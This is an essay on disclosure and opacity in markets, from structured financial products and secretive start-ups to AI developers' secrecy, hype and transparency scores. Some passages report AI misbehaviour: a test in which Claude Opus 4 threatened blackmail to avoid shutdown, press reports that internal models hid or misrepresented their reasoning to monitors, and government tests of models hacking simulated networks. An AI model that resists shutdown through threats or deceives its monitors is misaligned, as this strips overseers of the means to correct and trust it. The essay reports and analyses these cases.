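If the theory held exactly, every sender with a 2 or more would report it, and receivers would guess 1 whenever they saw a blank. Without feedback, receivers guessed almost 2.3 on average, so a sender with a 2 gained by keeping quiet, while a sender with a 3 lost. Senders seem to have understood this, since they put the average guess at 2.1 when the experimenters asked them afterwards.

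The same people reasoned less well as receivers. Those without feedback thought senders had reported 28% of the 2s, when the true figure was 43%. They knew silence was a bad sign but underestimated how bad. In a group that kept fixed roles, a final round with ten times the usual payoffs did not significantly reduce receivers' losses. Showing people how often senders had reported each number didn't improve their guesses either.

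Receivers did improve when they learned about their own mistakes. In the last 15 rounds, those with feedback guessed 1.50 on average when the true average was 1.46, so senders gained almost nothing by staying silent. Receivers without feedback still guessed 2.09 when the true average was 1.67. Jin and colleagues conclude that voluntary disclosure may work for the crunchiness of cereal, which anyone can judge, but not for the fat content of salad dressing. Buyers of credence goods are even worse off, because they may never find out what they bought.

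The experiment suggests that opacity is an asset mainly for weak products. Silence was worth about half a point on average, and only senders with a 1 or a 2 gained from it. Those with good numbers nearly always reported them. Competition among buyers may shrink the gain further. In a 1989 experiment by Forsythe, Isaac and Palfrey, buyers bid against each other for items of undisclosed quality, and the items' prices and quality unravelled roughly as the theory predicts.

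### Investments with complicated formulas

A seller can also disclose everything in a form that few buyers can use. European banks did this with retail structured products, which are household investments whose payout follows a fixed formula, usually linked to the stock market. *Catering to investors through product complexity* (Célérier and Vallée, 2016) gives the example of Jayanne 4, which the French bank Crédit Agricole sold in 2007. It promised buyers their money back after eight years, plus the larger of two amounts. The first was the total of yearly 5% credits, which were guaranteed for three years and then added only if none of four stock indices was below its starting level. The second was the average gain on the four indices, measured every six months and capped at 100%.

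Households put more than €2 billion into the investment product Jayanne 4. Its formula was public, but calculating a fair price would have required a mathematical model of how four stock markets move together. In 2015 it paid back 116% of the original investment, or about 1.8% a year.

Célérier and Vallée obtained descriptions of about 55,000 such formulas, covering products sold in 16 European countries between 2002 and 2010. A data company had written all the descriptions in the same plain English, so differences in the banks' prose could not distort the comparison. A computer program measured each product's complexity in three ways, counting the characters in the description, the scenarios that could affect the payout, and the features in the formula, such as a cap on gains or a clause that ends the investment early. The average product had 2.5 features, and the most complex had seven.

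Fixeo was a three-year investment product from 2010. If a European stock index stood at or above its starting level after 18 months, Fixeo ended and paid buyers 112% of their investment. Otherwise, it ran for the full three years and paid 124% if the index had recovered to its starting level by then. If the index had fallen by no more than 40%, buyers got their money back, and if it had fallen further, they bore the whole loss. In the best case, Fixeo returned 8% a year, a figure Célérier and Vallée call the headline rate. Banks advertised headline rates heavily and sometimes put them in product names. Among products that had one, the headline rate averaged 8.2%, while the benchmark interest rate averaged 3.7%.

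Célérier and Vallée estimated the banks' profit as the price households paid minus what it would have cost a bank to cover its obligations by trading in the financial markets. This hidden markup averaged 0.76% a year, or 3.8% over five years. Disclosed fees brought the five-year total to about 7%. Each extra feature was associated with a further 0.34 percentage points of hidden markup a year, nearly half the average. Disclosed fees did not rise with complexity, so customers could not see the extra profit. European rules had required sellers to disclose their fees since 2007, which may have encouraged banks to move their profit into the formula.

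Among matured products for which the final payout was available, buyers earned an average of 2% a year, 1.7 percentage points less than from a risk-free investment of the same length. More complex products returned less, by 0.40 percentage points a year for each extra feature in the paper's regression results, although the figure in its text is 0.58.

The estimates of the banks' margins are less reliable than the size of the database suggests. Pricing these formulas is laborious, so Célérier and Vallée priced only 141 products, all linked to the same stock index and issued in July 2009 or October 2010. The returns cover many more products, but they come from years that included a financial crisis, and a fair comparison would have to adjust for risk in more detail than the data allowed.

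It is also unclear whether complexity itself earned the money. The 2016 version of the paper presents complexity as a strategy banks used to attract customers seeking high returns. The journal version, Célérier and Vallée's *Catering to Investors Through Security Design* (2017), more cautiously calls it "a by-product of banks catering to yield-seeking investors". On this account, the headline rate attracts customers, and the bank needs a complicated formula because it cannot afford to pay 8% in every case. Even then, the bank benefits from opacity, because a customer who could price the formula would see the markup and could look for a better deal.

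Savings banks, whose customers tend to have low or middle incomes, sold more complex products than commercial banks did, which fits the suspicion that complexity works best on people who are least able to see through it. But Vokata (2022) warns that exploitation is hard to prove from high prices and complicated terms alone, because researchers cannot observe everything that buyers want. A nervous saver may willingly pay for a guarantee that an economist thinks overpriced. Swedish banks introduced products with capital guarantees between 2002 and 2007, and *Can Security Design Foster Household Risk‐Taking?* (Célérier, Sodini and Vallée, 2023) links their spread to higher expected returns on households' investments, especially among people who had been reluctant to take risks. The guarantees made these products more complicated than a plain share fund, but they apparently persuaded cautious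 households to put money into shares.

### Experienced buyers

If sellers profit from complexity because it confuses buyers, they should profit less from it when buyers are experienced. De Genaro, Liberti and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Product Complexity, Investor Experience, and Returns*, using the Brazilian securities regulator's records of who bought each structured product. They followed about 43,000 products and 151,000 investors from 2016 to 2019, and counted investors as experienced if they had traded shares or derivatives before buying their first structured product.

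Complex and simple products earned similar returns before any adjustment. After De Genaro and colleagues adjusted for the issuing bank, the selling firm, the underlying assets and the time of issue, complex products returned 3.5% less on average. Inexperienced investors bore most of this shortfall. In the unadjusted figures, they earned 2.6% a year less on complex products than on simple ones. The same comparison was 5.86 percentage points more favorable for experienced investors, who earned more on complex products.

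Market experience mattered more here than formal education. The experienced investors were younger, less wealthy and less likely to have a degree than the others. They were also more likely to buy through independent brokers, who offer products from several banks. The poor returns on complex products were concentrated in those that banks sold directly, particularly banks with thin capital or many customer complaints. De Genaro and colleagues infer that brokers screen out bad products to protect their reputations.

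Experienced investors may differ from others in ways the regulator does not record, so the study can't show that experience alone protected them. But it suggests that a bank can charge for opacity only while its customers lack both the knowledge to judge the product and access to someone who will judge it for them. A broker can protect customers by refusing to sell the worst products, even without explaining the formula.

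### Complex products that are good

The Brazilian results also show that a complex product can be worth buying. *The Good, the Bad, and the Complex* (Asriyan, Foarta and Vanasco, 2023) explains why the seller of a good product might deliberately make it hard to understand, even if all buyers are rational.

In their model, the seller privately decides whether to make a good or a bad product and whether to complicate it. The buyer can see how complex the product is but not how much of that complexity was deliberate. She studies the product and judges whether it is good. Her chance of error rises with complexity from zero to one half, which is no better than guessing. The seller wants her to accept the product and earns more if she accepts a bad one.

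She accepts if the probability that the product is good is at least

(w₀ − w_B) / (w_G − w_B),

where w_G and w_B are the values to her of a good and a bad product, and w₀ is the value of walking away. If these are 10, 0 and 5, she needs a probability of at least one half.

Suppose a buyer begins 80% confident that a product is good, and that sellers of good and bad products complicate them equally, so she can't infer quality from complexity. If her verdict on the product is wrong 10% of the time, an unfavorable verdict lowers her confidence to 31% and she doesn't buy. The seller of a good product then loses one sale in ten to her mistakes. If the product is so complex that her verdict is wrong 30% of the time, an unfavorable verdict lowers her confidence only to 63% and she buys anyway, so the seller of a good product gains by making it more complicated.

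The incentive reverses when the buyer begins with only 20% confidence. She will refuse a very complex product whatever she concludes about it. The seller of a bad product therefore has nothing to lose by making it simpler, and she might then examine it and wrongly conclude that it is good.

Products can get better or worse as they become more complex, depending on why complexity rises. If sellers' and buyers' interests become more closely aligned, sellers make better products and buyers trust them more and examine the products less, so complexity and quality rise together. If buyers instead just want the product more, they also examine it less, but sellers respond by making it more complex and worse. Weaker competition has the same effect, because buyers with fewer alternatives are more willing to accept what they are offered. Asriyan and colleagues suggest that European structured products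 became more complex and worse because demand for apparently safe investments grew along with trust in financial advisers.

That is one possible reading of the European data, and the model was not built to test it against the alternative that banks exploited confused customers. It also assumes that buyers can never judge the product perfectly. If a seller could make quality completely clear, all products would be good and simple. Customers often cannot judge a language model's answers that well. A trusted developer could therefore benefit from complexity even if its product were excellent, because customers would rely on its reputation and overlook an occasional bad impression. This benefit depends on trust the developer already has, much as Sperber's gurus depend on readers who already admire them.

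### Start-ups that publish little

Households are easy to confuse, but professional investors have more expertise and more reason to use it. If silence lowers what they will pay, highly valued companies should be fairly open about the work their value depends on. The blood-testing company Theranos was an exception. In *Stealth research*, Ioannidis (2015) noted that it had appeared in the *Wall Street Journal*, *Fortune* and *Forbes* but not in the peer-reviewed medical literature, apart from two unrelated articles that its employees co-wrote. Theranos reached a valuation of $9 billion and raised more than $700 million, according to HealthExec, before it collapsed amid allegations of fraud.

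In *Stealth research* (2019), Ioana Cristea, Eli Cahan and John Ioannidis then looked for the same pattern in 47 health-care "unicorns", start-ups that had reached a value of at least $1 billion. Eighteen were still private, and 29 had since been sold or listed on a stock exchange. According to MedCity News (2019), the private companies had published 425 papers, of which 34 were highly cited (at least 50 times), and the others had published 413, of which 47 were highly cited. MedTech Dive reports that 10 of the 18 private companies and 12 of the 29 others had no highly cited papers.

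Telecare Aware's *Where's the evidence?* quotes the study's finding of a "negative, non-statistically significant association" between a company's valuation and its number of published or highly cited papers. *Voice is the New Blood*, an analysis of start-ups that use AI to detect illness from people's voices, overstates this result by citing it as evidence that publishing does not affect a company's valuation "in any way". A sample of 47 companies could easily miss a moderate effect. The sample also mixed drug developers with businesses that had little science to publish, such as the insurer Oscar Health and the appointment-booking service Zocdoc. Two companies, 23andMe and Adaptive Biotechnologies, together produced 196 of the papers.

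A lack of publications also doesn't show that investors bought without seeing the science. In MedCity News' *What’s behind sky-high valuations of biopharma startups?* (2019), Robert Nelsen of the investment firm ARCH Venture Partners says he would rather a company hid its work from outsiders for as long as it could, while showing it to its investors. Before investing, ARCH asks Nobel Prize winners and other scientists for their opinion. It doesn't pay them, so that only those who find the science exciting will spend time on it. Nelsen calls a start-up that keeps its work secret from ARCH "a blinking red light", and says this was one reason the firm turned down Theranos.

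Nelsen's account fits the unravelling argument. A start-up can prove its quality privately to the investors who set its price, and they can assume the worst if it stays silent. It can still keep its methods from competitors, who aren't investing in it. Public silence may therefore be valuable or harmless, while silence towards investors should cost the company money. It doesn't always do so, since other investors funded Theranos without insisting on the evidence that ARCH wanted.

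The later histories of these few companies don't settle whether private checking works, because drugs often fail for reasons that openness would not have revealed. Enobia had published nothing when the drug company Alexion agreed in 2011 to buy it for up to $1.08 billion, and Enobia's treatment for a rare bone disease later won approval in the United States. But AbbVie paid $10.2 billion in 2016 for Stemcentrx, whose main cancer drug proved ineffective in a late-stage trial.

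Mandatory disclosure gives a better comparison, because companies do not choose when to disclose. In 1964 the United States extended the reporting duties of companies listed on stock exchanges to large companies whose shares traded outside them. Michael Greenstone, Paul Oyer and Annette Vissing-Jorgensen found in a 2006 study that shares of the companies most affected rose compared with those of similar companies that were unaffected. If secrecy had been valuable to shareholders, the shares should have fallen. The companies could have published the same information voluntarily. Their managers may have gained from secrecy at the shareholders' expense, or investors may have trusted the figures more once the law required them. But the law covered financial reports and information about management, not the technical knowledge that rivals would most like to copy.

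## Whether mystery helps to sell AI

Shareholders seem to value disclosure, but people choosing a chatbot or an app may not. AI may appeal to them partly because they don't know how it works, much as Sperber's gurus benefit from readers who cannot follow them.

### Customers who know less about AI

*Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) reports that people who know less about AI tend to be more open to using it. In four polls, between 64% and 74% of respondents expected the opposite, and all 36 executives surveyed at a European insurance company said they would aim AI products at customers who knew more about the technology.

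Most of the evidence from Tully and colleagues linked lower knowledge of AI to more positive views of it. They first compared 27 countries, using a late 2021 Ipsos survey that asked adults whether they agreed with four statements, such as that AI products made their lives easier. Average agreement by country ranged from 37% to 80%. They measured knowledge of AI with a Tortoise Media index that combines AI jobs, programming activity and coursework. Each doubling of a country's score was associated with agreement about six percentage points lower, or a little under four after adjusting for health, education and income.

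That index mostly counts specialists, so a country can score high even if its public knows little about AI. The survey also predates ChatGPT. Six further studies avoided the first problem by giving individuals a multiple-choice test. One version had 25 questions on where companies use AI, how it works, good practice and regulation. The other had 17 questions, which Claude and ChatGPT wrote based on a published list of competencies.

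| Participants | Questions in test | Measure of receptivity to AI | Change per extra correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 234 undergraduates | 25 | Would use a chatbot for written assignments (1–5) | −0.05 |
| 401 online workers | 17 | Reported use of five kinds of AI tool in the past six months (1–5) | −0.09 |
| 1,006 US adults, a representative sample | 25 | Prefer AI to a human for five tasks (1–7) | −0.10 |
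| 1,000 online participants | 17 | General attitude to AI products (1–7) | −0.04 |
| 1,099 online workers | 25 | Prefer AI to a human for 26 tasks (1–7) | −0.05 |
| 1,006 members of a consumer panel | 17 | Prefer AI to a human for ten tasks (1–7) | −0.12 or +0.08, depending on the tasks |

The size of the link varies a lot. In the representative American sample, people who answered ten more questions correctly rated their preference for AI about one point lower on the seven-point scale, and test scores accounted for roughly 10% of the variation between people. In the survey of general attitudes, test scores accounted for about 0.5%. People with higher scores were more willing to adopt other kinds of new technology, so a general taste for gadgets does not explain the link.

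Tully and colleagues think the link arises because AI seems magical to people who understand it less. For example, an AI system might predict how funny people will find a joke. Someone who knows about pattern-matching sees how a program could do this without a sense of humour, but someone who doesn't may credit it with one, find that magical and feel awe. Participants with lower scores did agree more with statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems like wizardry". But in the representative sample, perceived magic accounted for only about 10% to 30% of the link, and people who already like AI may be more willing to call it magical.

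The consumer-panel study is better evidence because its tasks varied. Some participants considered work that seems to need human qualities, such as writing an opinionated editorial. Others considered work from the same fields that seems to need them less, such as checking facts for a news outlet. People who knew less about AI were keener on it for the first kind of work but less keen on it for the second, as the magic explanation predicts.

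This commercial advantage is limited, though, because magic helps most with the tasks for which customers are least inclined to use AI. At the average level of knowledge, people's preference for AI was more than a point lower for tasks that seem to need human qualities than for other tasks. On the study's estimates, AI would appeal equally for both kinds of task only to someone who got about four of the 17 questions right, when the average was ten.

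Tully and colleagues warn that companies may make AI less attractive if they demystify it to reach more people. They suggest that marketing to people who know little about AI may benefit from "an aura of magic", but say companies should not exploit these customers. Their studies measured people's knowledge without changing it, because teaching people about AI takes time. People who know more may differ in other ways, so explaining AI to a customer might not put them off.

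Nobody in these studies bought anything. The students considered a free chatbot, and the closest the studies came to measuring real behaviour was asking people what they remembered using. A company's secrecy is also different from its customers' ignorance, because few customers would read a list of training data even if OpenAI published one.

*The Impact of Transparency in AI Systems on Users' Data-Sharing Intentions* (2025) comes closer to the comparison needed because its experiment varied the product. It compared people's willingness to give data to an opaque "black-box" AI system, a transparent "white-box" one and a human expert. The researchers expected people to be more willing to give data to the white box than to the black box. Average willingness was 5.82 for the white box and 6.02 for the black box, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

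*Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* found the opposite pattern to Tully's. Of the patients who called themselves AI experts, 80% felt positive about hospitals and clinics that use AI in diagnosis, compared with 46% of those who said they knew nothing about AI. The patients rated their own knowledge rather than taking a test, and enthusiasts may overrate theirs. Patients may also see diagnosis as data analysis, the sort of task for which Tully's pattern reversed.

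### Mystery as an excuse

Mystery could also help a developer by discouraging awkward questions. *Enchanted Determinism* (Campolo and Crawford, 2020) describes a way of talking about deep learning, the technique behind today's language models. This talk presents the systems as magical and beyond current scientific explanation, yet able to detect who people are and what they feel with superhuman accuracy. The claimed accuracy is a reason to use the systems, and the mystery protects their makers from having to account for what the systems do.

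Campolo and Crawford discuss the attempt to infer people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces. A company selling such a system could advertise its success rate and answer objections to a result by saying that nobody knows how the system reached it. Campolo and Crawford distinguish this from ordinary hype, which covers up a product's failures, because enchantment works when the system succeeds, at least by its makers' own measure. Enchantment also extends well beyond sales departments. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, for instance, called deep learning "still a kind of magic".

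Their evidence consists of statements by researchers and commentators, which can show that this talk is common but not that it has helped anyone make a sale or defeat a lawsuit. Comparisons with magic are also sometimes unflattering. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus likened AI to alchemy in 1965 to discredit it, and Ali Rahimi of Google later used the same word to describe how little researchers understood about why some models work.

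Salvaggio (2025) argues in *The Black Box Myth* that the industry's talk of black boxes helps to sell AI systems by making them seem more mysterious than they are. He argues that it also encourages confusion about "what can and cannot be known". The weights may be inscrutable, but developers could easily publish the training data, the standards they used to assess it, and the system prompt (the hidden text that tells a model how to behave). Salvaggio calls these design decisions. If the public thinks the whole system is unknowable, developers can use the inscrutability of the weights as an excuse to keep these decisions secret.

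Salvaggio's example of a misleading black-box story concerns a test in which Anthropic told its model Claude Opus 4 that an engineer planned to shut it down, and gave it emails implying that the engineer was having an affair. The model threatened blackmail in 84% of cases. Some press coverage linked this to the mysterious inner workings of superhuman systems. Salvaggio argues that the testers left the model only two options, blackmail or shutdown, and that it produced text to suit the scenario.

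Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has done as much as anyone to publicise how little developers understand their own models. In the essay Salvaggio quotes, Amodei wrote that outsiders are "surprised and alarmed" to learn this, and that they are right to be. Salvaggio concedes that the statement is accurate in context. It is a technical statement, which Amodei made to argue for interpretability research that would remove the mystery. A company that wanted to keep its models mysterious would be unwise to campaign for such research. *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak* (Olson, 2026) reports that Amodei was still saying in September 2026 that researchers understood only "a tiny fraction" of what happens inside their models, while proposing that developers slow down their most advanced work.

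Salvaggio also gives a reason to doubt that mystery is good for business. He argues that a technology its makers cannot control is just a "shoddy system" unless it inspires awe. He calls interpretability the industry's "Holy Grail", partly because better control would let companies make their products more distinctive. These points do not resolve his complaint about secrecy.

### Danger as advertising

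Developers also tell the public that their products could cause a catastrophe. Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that these warnings help sell the products, because customers will assume that a technology able to end civilisation can manage their email. He accepts that the risks may be real, and says the warnings have this effect "intentional or not".

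In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) replies to a stronger version of the charge, that companies invent the danger to make money. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no company affiliation, in which over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. He adds that the leaders now giving these warnings were already giving them before they had AI companies. This is a good answer to the accusation of bad faith, but it does not refute Serazio's point, because a sincere warning can still impress a customer.

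Serazio offers no sales figures to show that mystery helps to sell AI. In Tully's survey of general attitudes, people who knew less about AI were both more afraid of it and more in awe of it. They were also more interested in it, and this difference was clearer after accounting for their fear and their doubts about its abilities. Awe seems to attract consumers in spite of fear. Serazio's research on more than seventy television commercials for AI found themes of empowerment and efficiency, which suggests that advertisers prefer to reassure people. If talk of danger sells anything, the buyers are more likely to be investors, who want to know how powerful the technology might become.

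Critics often trace the tactic to GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. OpenAI at first published only a small version. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), the company's report, explains that releasing the model in stages gave it time to study the risks of misuse. OpenAI released larger versions in May, August and November, and with the last it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". By then several outside researchers had reproduced the work in whole or in part, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

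The publicity around OpenAI's warning that GPT-2 could be misused may have helped the company's reputation, but OpenAI released the code and the weights, so it was not using the warning to sell GPT-2. The lack of misuse does not prove that the warning was insincere, either. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, said the company wanted to give the field an example to learn from before the stakes were high.

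### The terms for Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software, but did not put it on general sale. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names the launch partners that could use it for defence, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and says that more than 40 other organisations had access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free usage and set a price for participants of $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. WaveSpeedAI's *Mythos Pricing and Access* (2026), a vendor's guide, gives prices of $5 and $25 for Opus 4.8, the most capable model that ordinary customers could buy when the guide was written.

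Mythos Preview's price was five times higher, which could reflect a premium for exclusivity, the model's greater capability, or the possibly higher cost of running it. The price gap alone isn't enough to tell which. Anthropic also gave up whatever it would have earned from everyone it turned away.

The model was also not especially opaque to the people using it. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that Anthropic published a 244-page account of its capabilities. The partners could also try it on their own code, while the public had to take more on trust. Any mystique around Mythos Preview mainly influenced people who could not buy it, although some of them might later invest in Anthropic by buying its shares.

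Some observers took the danger seriously but also saw a sales pitch. The Star's *Mythos AI alarm bells* (2026) quotes David Sacks, who leads President Trump's council of advisers on technology, as saying that the world had "no choice" but to take the threat seriously and that Anthropic had "a history of scare tactics". Alex Stamos, a security specialist at the start-up Corridor, acknowledged the threat from AI hackers but mocked the company's "marketing schtick".

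A reputation for dangerous products can also reduce a developer's sales. The US government placed export controls on a successor model, Anthropic's Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* records that Mythos 5 became unavailable to customers for a time, and that Anthropic restored it to some American organisations after the government approved. Mythos 5.2 remains restricted to vetted cyberdefenders and life scientists.

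### Models that nobody outside can see

The public knows even less about models that developers have not released. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios in November, reported that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. More than two dozen sources described the debates. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Sources also said the most advanced models had hidden their reasoning or produced misleading accounts of it to satisfy human monitors.

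This would be an odd advertisement, because the employees said they feared executives would put profits before safety, and a company that cannot release its best model cannot sell it to the public. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

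The same report nevertheless says that both companies have models far more powerful than any they sell. This claim is flattering and hard for outsiders to verify, though they can check part of it. An unreleased version of Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for more than 150 years, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped to prove hundreds of other results. Mathematicians can examine the proofs without access to the models, but the public depends on the companies and anonymous sources to learn whether the models deceive their monitors.

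### Checking the warnings

Warnings about hacking are easier to test than warnings about extinction. The British government's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview on a simulated attack on a company network, and the model became the first to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The network was small and weakly defended, but the result supported Anthropic's claim that the model was better at hacking than its predecessors. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon reached a similar level, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

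OpenAI then issued its own warning before it released GPT-6 Astra, saying it could not rule out that the model had reached "Critical", a level in its safety rules for models that can attack well-defended systems without human help. The institute had meanwhile spent five months building a harder test, a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberate way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that both models broke in on every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

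Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports 12 completed runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 for GPT-6 Astra. The typical successful run cost $168 with the newer model and $429 with the older one. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, said his staff had expected the test "to hold for a lot longer". The institute said the results supported OpenAI's view that both models met the Critical threshold.

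A misconfiguration affected the test, and the institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so, as AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states, the results do not reflect what members of the public can do with the models. Even so, a government body with nothing to sell found roughly what the developer had warned of, so it is no longer reasonable to dismiss the companies' warnings about hacking as marketing fiction. The test provides little evidence about extinction, and none about whether the warnings brought in customers. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra with the Critical rating attached, so a true announcement could both alarm security staff and impress buyers.

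### Buyers with expertise

Experts might resist mystery and pay less for a system they cannot inspect. Recent evidence comes mostly from doctors, and the results depend on how researchers ask the question. *Expectations of Intensive Care Physicians Regarding an AI-Based Decision Support System* surveyed 171 doctors about a proposed tool to help decide when a patient could come off kidney-replacement treatment. Of these, 95% said it was important to understand the criteria behind the tool's predictions, and 75% wanted it to show how certain those predictions were. *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration*, a review, also found many studies in which doctors trusted AI more when it provided explanations.

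Other doctors are less demanding. *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications* reports interviews with clinicians about software that reads electrocardiograms, the traces of a heart's electrical activity. Most did not particularly want to know how it reached a decision, as long as high accuracy was guaranteed. Some compared it to their own judgement, which they also found hard to explain, and one wanted "to know less" because staff were already overwhelmed. The 14 critical-care specialists interviewed for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* cared more about clear explanations, especially in complex or unfamiliar cases, but they also valued accuracy and fit with their working routine.

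People can easily say yes when an interviewer offers them an explanation. *When Do Physicians Trust AI?* instead gave doctors case descriptions with different amounts of information about the AI tool, and the amount made no difference to their views on using it. This matches the result of the data-sharing experiment.

None of these studies recorded a purchase, so they cannot show that a hospital would pay less for an opaque system. They suggest that experts will more readily accept a system they don't understand than one whose performance is kept secret. The clinicians who were happy not to know how the software worked still wanted a guarantee that it was accurate, and the companies in Project Glasswing could test Mythos Preview, which nobody could fully explain, on their own software.

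## What AI developers keep secret and what they gain by it

A hospital may insist on proof that a diagnostic tool is accurate, but few customers ask how much computing power went into a model or where its data came from. If developers benefit from keeping such facts secret, it is probably because they are withholding them from rivals who could copy the work, claimants who could sue over it and officials who could regulate it.

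### Scoring disclosure

Since 2023 a group of university researchers has published the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates the companies that build large general-purpose models. In the third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) asked 100 yes-or-no questions about each company's flagship model. Thirty-four concern what went into the model, such as data, labour and computing power, 30 the model itself and its release, and 36 what happens afterwards, such as who uses it and how the company handles misuse. Each yes earns a point for disclosure, so a company that disclosed paying its data workers badly would earn the same point as one that disclosed paying them well.

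The researchers invited 23 companies to report on themselves. Seven did, and the researchers compiled reports on six others from public sources. Two people scored every answer separately and agreed 89% of the time. The companies could then correct or add to the record. By the end of this stage, scores had risen by almost ten points on average.

The 13 companies averaged 40.7 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. Meta fell from 60 to 31 and the French developer Mistral from 55 to 18. Meta had published no technical report for its new flagship, Llama 4. Mistral had replaced its downloadable flagship model with one whose weights it did not release.

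The fall in the average exaggerates the change. Fifty-five of the 100 questions were new in 2025, only nine were the same as before, and the researchers had made several of the others stricter. Four companies were also new (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI), and they averaged 21.5. The nine companies that appeared in both years lost only five or six points on average. Excluding Meta and Mistral, the other seven gained slightly on average because of large rises at IBM and Writer. But some companies did withdraw facts they had once published. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gave the size of its training data as 1.2 trillion tokens in 2024 and gave no figure in 2025.

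Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), a summary by members of the same team, lists four subjects on which the whole industry is opaque: training data, the computing power used in training, how people use the models, and the models' effects on society. Companies earned only 15% of the available points for describing basic properties of their data, such as its size and languages. Only IBM and Writer disclosed what their models cost to build. IBM put its total at $10 million, including $2 million for the main training run.

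### Why some companies disclose more

The table shows the 2025 scores with three facts that might help to explain them.

| Developer | Score | Main customers | Weights public | Who wrote the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | Businesses | Yes | The company |
| Writer | 72 | Businesses | No | The company |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | Businesses | Yes | The company |
| Anthropic | 46 | Both | No | The researchers |
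| Google | 41 | Both | No | The company |
| Amazon | 39 | Businesses | No | The company |
| OpenAI | 35 | Both | No | The company |
| DeepSeek | 32 | Both | Yes | The researchers |
| Meta | 31 | Consumers | Yes | The company |
| Alibaba | 26 | Both | Yes | The researchers |
| Mistral | 18 | Both | No | The researchers |
| Midjourney | 14 | Consumers | No | The researchers |
| xAI | 14 | Both | No | The researchers |

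Wan and colleagues infer from this spread that disclosure depends mainly on how much a company cares about it, not on industry-wide incentives. An AI company can choose to disclose a lot, as IBM did with a score of 95, or very little, as xAI did with a score of 14.

But the 13 companies don't all face the same incentives. The four that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68, more than twice the average of those that sell to both businesses and consumers. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the gap was widest on data, computing power and other ingredients, where the business sellers earned about five times as many points as the other companies. A business that builds a model into its own product takes on some of the model's legal and technical risks, so it has reason to ask what went into the model. IBM uses disclosure as a selling point, and its advertising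 contrasts its models with others "trained on pirated data".

The companies whose models would be most valuable to copy also disclose the least about how they built them. A company that spent $10 million on a model gives away less by describing it than one that spent far more. Wan and colleagues observe that developers say the least about computing power for the models thought to have used the most of it. They also write that copyright suits and competition over computing power create "systemic incentives for opacity".

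Who writes the report also affects the score. Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54, while those whose reports the researchers wrote averaged 25, partly because a company can add facts that no outsider could find. The gap was narrower, at 4.6 points against 3.5, on six questions that depend on something already public, such as released code. Mistral wrote its own report in 2024 but not in 2025, so some of the drop in its score may reflect less effort put into the form.

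Companies' priorities still explain part of the spread in scores. Amazon also sells mainly to businesses but scored only 39. IBM's score rose 31 points in a single year, which is hard to attribute to its customers because they were businesses before and after. But a company's priorities depend partly on who buys from it and how much it has to lose.

### What rivals could copy

When companies told the researchers why they withheld information, they mostly cited competition. Anthropic answered 27 of the 100 questions with the same sentence, saying that the information was proprietary and withheld "to protect competitive advantages and intellectual property". Because it gave the same reason each time, it probably did not weigh each disclosure separately. Google declined to answer 30 questions and sometimes gave more specific reasons. It argued that the number of operations in a training run,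 combined with the number of weights, the model's design and a summary of its data, could help a competitor work out Google's methods.

The arithmetic supports Google. In a model that uses all its weights on every token, the operations needed for the main stage of training are roughly

6 × (number of weights) × (number of training tokens).

A rival that knows any two of a model's training compute, number of weights and number of training tokens can calculate the third. If a run took 6 × 10²⁵ operations and the model has a trillion weights, the developer must have trained it on about ten trillion tokens. The rival would then know how a leading company divides its computing power between a bigger model and more data, which is expensive to discover by experiment. The rival would still have to find the data and learn how to prepare it.

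Anthropic has accepted a less persuasive outside assessment to keep such knowledge from competitors. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined how far AI was speeding up research inside the company. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, telling it that this was confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". An assessment is less persuasive without its evidence, so Anthropic evidently thought protecting the secrets was more important. Its judgement could be wrong, but it is better evidence of their value than a sentence on a form.

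### Hidden reasoning

Many recent models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. OpenAI released one of the first, o1, in September 2024 and hid most of this text. ChatGPT users saw a summary. Software developers who built products on o1 paid for every reasoning token but, according to Asimov Addendum's *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent*, did not receive even a summary.

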